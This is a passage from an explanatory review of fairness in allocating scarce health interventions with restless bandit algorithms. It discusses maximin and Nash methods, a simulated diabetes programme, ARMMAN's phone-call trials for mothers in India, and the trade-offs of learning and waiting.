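In the paper's example, two groups share two treatments. With *b* treatments, the first group's outcome is 2*b* + 1 and the second's is 4(*b* + 1), so without treatment they have 1 and 4. The maximin method gives both treatments to the first group, because the first treatment raises its outcome only to 3, still below the second group's 4. The second treatment raises it to 5. The Nash method gives the first treatment to the first group, because going from 1 to 3 triples that group's outcome, while going from 4 to 8 would only double the second group's. It gives the next treatment to the second group, because that still doubles the second group's outcome but would raise the first group's by only two-thirds.

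| Goal | Outcomes | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | (1, 12) | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Nash | (3, 8) | 11 | 3 | 24 |
| Maximin | (5, 4) | 9 | 4 | 20 |

The Nash method is biased towards small groups. Suppose one group has 10 people and another has 100, everyone can expect one healthy month, and a treatment adds another. The first treatment would raise the small group's total from 10 to 11, or 10%, but would raise the large group's by only 1%. All ten people in the small group therefore get treatment before anyone in the large one. Dividing each total by the group's size doesn't help, because the percentages stay the same. Killian and colleagues instead copy people in the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, divide the treatments, and then scale each group's share back to its real size. With ten treatments, about one would go to the small group and nine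 to the large one. The correction relies on an approximation that they did not prove, though it held up in their simulations.

The maximin method has a different weakness. It can give treatments to people who don't benefit from them, as we would expect from Arrow and Harsanyi's objection. Killian and colleagues simulated 100 people in five groups, two of which did not respond to treatment. With 20 treatments per period, the maximin and corrected Nash methods achieved almost the same total as ranking by index, and outcomes were 20 and 10 times more equal, respectively, as measured by the Gini index. With 33 treatments per period, the maximin method gave many of them to the two groups that couldn't benefit, and the total fell, while the Nash method gave them to the groups that could.

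Some members of a group can also be neglected even when group averages are equal, as Sood and colleagues point out. The planner still ranks people by index within each group, so some may never get treatment. The method also requires the relevant groups to be specified in advance.

### Simulated diabetes care

Killian and colleagues built their most detailed simulation around a phone-based diabetes programme with 300 patients and 75 interventions a month, over 20 months. Each patient's state includes both health and engagement:

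- Their average blood sugar (HbA1c) is either below 8, the target, or not.
- They are engaged with the programme, using it without responding to staff, or gone for good.
- A memory of earlier engagement delays the effect of an intervention on blood sugar by three months.

The score is a weighted average of engagement and health, and the planner chooses the weights. If only engagement counts, a plan can score well by keeping people in the programme without making them healthier. Killian and colleagues found that giving engagement a quarter of the weight raised engagement by about 10% with hardly any loss of blood-sugar control.

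The comparison covered six groups defined by age and sex. When only blood sugar counted, the maximin method achieved almost the same total as ranking by index, and outcomes were 1.5 times more equal. When health and engagement had equal weight, outcomes were 2.5 times more equal. The figure in the paper's introduction is higher, with outcomes three times more balanced under plans that kept 90% of the greatest possible gains.

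The background figures came from insurance records of 35,000 patients and from dropout rates in a programme that mostly meets in person. Killian and colleagues had no public data on how patients respond to a digital programme, so they assumed that engagement raises a patient's monthly chance of reaching the target by a quarter in the youngest group and by three-quarters in the oldest. These assumptions help create the inequality that the researchers' methods then reduce. The simulation suggests that equality can be achieved with little loss of overall benefit when groups respond somewhat differently, but it doesn't measure how differently real groups respond.

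### Phone calls to mothers in India

The largest field test of restless bandits in health first improved engagement and only later measured health behaviour. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's international poverty line. About 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme had 200,000 women enrolled but enough staff for only 1,000 calls a week. Calling everyone once would take almost four years.

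Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, the system that chose whom to call. It ran from April 2022 to 2025 and served more than 350,000 women. It counted a woman as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The system used details such as each woman's age, income, education and language to predict how likely she was to start or stop listening, with and without a call. It then ranked women by Whittle index.

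Two randomised trials measured its effect on listening by adding up how far engagement fell below its starting level each week.

| Trial | How staff chose whom to call | Loss of engagement prevented, compared with no calls |
|---|---|---|
| 23,003 women, 7 weeks | Index | 32% (*p* = 0.044) |
| | Taking turns | 5% (*p* = 0.74) |
| 9,000 women, 6 weeks of calls | Index, model trained to predict accurately | 10% |
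| | Index, model trained to choose calls well | 31% |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the calls made no difference. In the first trial, the direct comparison between the index and taking turns gave a *p*-value of 0.098, which is suggestive but not firm evidence that the index was better. The second trial compared two ways of training the prediction model. The more successful one adjusted the model to improve the choice of calls, even if its predictions became less accurate. It prevented the loss of 560 weeks of listening, compared with 181 for the other. Each group was due to receive 1,800 calls, so the better system saved only about one week of listening for every three calls.

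ARMMAN also limited each woman to one call. This spreads calls more widely, but it conflicts with the theory behind the index, which assumes that a planner can treat the same person again. If each person can be treated only once, the planner also has to decide when to treat them. Xiong and colleagues simulated 200 patients using breathing machines for sleep apnoea, each of whom could get help only once. Ranking by Whittle index achieved only 46% of the best possible result. The researchers designed a new index that accounts for the limit.

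### From listening to health

In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether the calls changed what women knew and did. They randomly assigned 34,453 women, in three cohorts, to a group that could receive calls or one that could not. The system selected 4,495 women in each group, but health workers phoned only those in the first. Months later, interviewers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to asked her about her health and her baby. The researchers then compared women with similar indices in the two groups.

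Over eight weeks, listening rose by 3.6% among women selected for calls and fell by 8.5% in the comparison group. The paper highlights three answers from the first two cohorts:

| Answer | Without a call | With a call | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

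Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three improvements as statistically significant, but the result for iron misses the usual threshold of 0.05. They compared 22 answers, so about one should pass that threshold by chance, and two did. They found no significant difference in the third cohort, and suggest that those women already listened so often that extra listening taught them little.

The birth-weight result is also hard to interpret. Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a sign that mothers were better informed, yet 99% of women in both groups said they knew their baby's weight. Answers of 2.5 or more counted as correct, and 2.5 kilograms is the usual threshold for low birth weight, so the score seems to measure how heavy the babies were. If so, the calls may have improved babies' health directly, which would be a more important finding but a surprising one for a single phone call.

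Only 3,469 of the 4,495 selected women answered the health worker's call, and the researchers surveyed only women who had. The comparison group was not limited in this way, so it included women who might never have answered a call. Matching women by index reduces this difference but may not remove it. The survey was answered by 701 of the selected women and 850 women in the comparison group.

Even if the calls improved health, the trial doesn't show that choosing women by index was the reason, because it compared calls with no calls. Women chosen at random might have benefited as much. The health worker's advice could also have helped directly, whether or not the woman listened to more messages afterwards.

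Neither Verma and colleagues nor Dasgupta and colleagues break down the benefits by income, education or language, although the programme records all three. This matters because the system favours women whose listening is likely to improve if they are called, and they may not be the women at greatest medical risk. To be eligible, a woman must also have answered a message in the past four weeks. This rule avoids calls to dead numbers, but it excludes women who share a phone or lose their connection for a month. A fairness test among eligible women would miss them, as the monthly test missed South's frailest patients.

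### Ventilators and other shared equipment

Ranking by index treats patients as separate until the budget runs out. In intensive care, a ventilator that goes to one patient may be unavailable to others for days, so a good decision depends on how everyone's illness is likely to develop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023) proposes learning to make such decisions with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each possible decision. The network is built on a transformer, which can compare all the patients at once, so one patient's priority can depend on who else needs a ventilator. The goal is to improve both patients' outcomes and the fairness of the allocation.

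If a system like this learns from hospital records, it also learns their distortions. It is also harder to check than an index. A clinic can recalculate Hillside's index of 5 by hand and explain it to a patient, but it can't easily do either with a neural network's estimate.

*Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (2026) extends the index itself, with the goal of fair outcomes among jobs with deadlines. Some treatments also have deadlines, but the paper studies scheduling in general, not patients.

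### Learning who responds

An index's accuracy depends on the transition probabilities used to compute it, and an error in them can keep the service from collecting the data that would correct it. Suppose a third town is exactly like Hillside, but only one of its first five treated patients recovers. The service estimates the chance of recovery at 20% instead of 50%, and the town's index falls from 5 to 2. If treatment is scarce, the town gets no more of it, so the service never discovers the error. The chance that at most one of the first five patients recovers is 19%.

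Li and Varakantham use Thompson sampling to deal with this. Each period, the program draws a plausible value for every unknown probability and ranks people as if those values were true. If it starts by treating every recovery rate for the drug as equally likely, then after one recovery in five it would draw a value above 50% about 11% of the time. In those periods, the town would outrank Hillside and get another chance. A minimum guarantee also helps, because the service keeps learning about everyone. But Sood and colleagues warn that a service that treats everybody never learns what happens without treatment.

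In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) study programs that make decisions about a population while still learning how it responds. Their program runs through a series of episodes, each with a fixed number of decisions. They prove that, with high probability, the total reward lost through lack of data on those responses and the total shortfall from a set fairness target both grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. The limit on the average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks, but halving it takes four times as many episodes.

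In simulations based partly on American income data, a rule designed for immediate reward and equal acceptance rates let the groups' qualifications diverge. The learning programs earned less reward early but raised qualifications in both groups, which brought larger rewards later.

The proof would be hard to apply to a clinic. An episode of 100 monthly decisions lasts over eight years, and a clinic can't return its patients to their original state for the next one. The proof also assumes that the program can observe the whole population, that the population responds in a fixed and fairly simple way, and that some rule can meet the fairness target by some margin. Yin and colleagues accept that only real deployment could validate such methods, and that this may raise ethical problems. A limit on total unfairness also does little to protect the first patients, who may bear most of it.

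### The first patients pay for the knowledge

Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, study this conflict in ordinary bandits, where each patient comes once and the treatments' success rates never change. Suppose a hospital has two drugs, one that cures 80% of patients and one that cures 20%, and doesn't know which is which. It assigns the first ten patients by coin toss, so each has a 50% chance of a cure. If it then knows which drug is better and gives it to the next 90 patients, each of them has an 80% chance.

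To score such a sequence, researchers use the *p*-mean. For chances *x*₁ to *x*ₙ it is

[(*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, 0.77 in the example. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes a version of Nash welfare, here 0.76. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum, 0.5. The minimum can't rise above 0.5 however many later patients benefit, because one patient has to go first.

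*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) calls this "no free fairness". For *p* below −1, its upper limit on the loss is useful only if the number of patients exceeds *p*² *k*^(|*p*|/2), where *k* is the number of treatments. With ten treatments, that is 1,600 patients for *p* = −4 and ten million for *p* = −10. Because these figures come from an upper limit, a better method might need fewer patients. Sarkar and colleagues ask how much of the loss from strict fairness is unavoidable and how much occurs because existing methods start by trying every treatment equally often.

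The conflict is harsher when patients deteriorate. Someone who gets the worse drug in a trial may be too ill to benefit from the better one later, and in a restless bandit the patients waiting for the results also lose health. If the first patients survive, a hospital could compensate them by giving them priority for later treatment, which requires a fairness memory.

### Waiting for better predictions

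A service could avoid experimenting by watching patients for longer before it treats anyone. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025), by Ali Shirali, Ariel Procaccia and Rediet Abebe, examines the drawback of that delay. Suppose 20 of a clinic's patients will become seriously ill within a year unless they get preventive treatment. A prediction made today would identify 12 of them. After six months of further tests, ten would already have fallen ill. The clinic could then identify 90% of those still at risk, so it would reach only nine people, three fewer than it could have reached today with less accurate predictions.

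Waiting also changes who gets help. The ten who fall ill first are likely to be the frailest, and the later prediction comes too late to help them. Waiting looks better if the clinic compares the accuracy of the two predictions, but treating 12 people now looks better if it counts everyone at risk on the first day. The clinic could also treat the patients whose risk is already clear and keep the remaining treatments until it knows more about the others.
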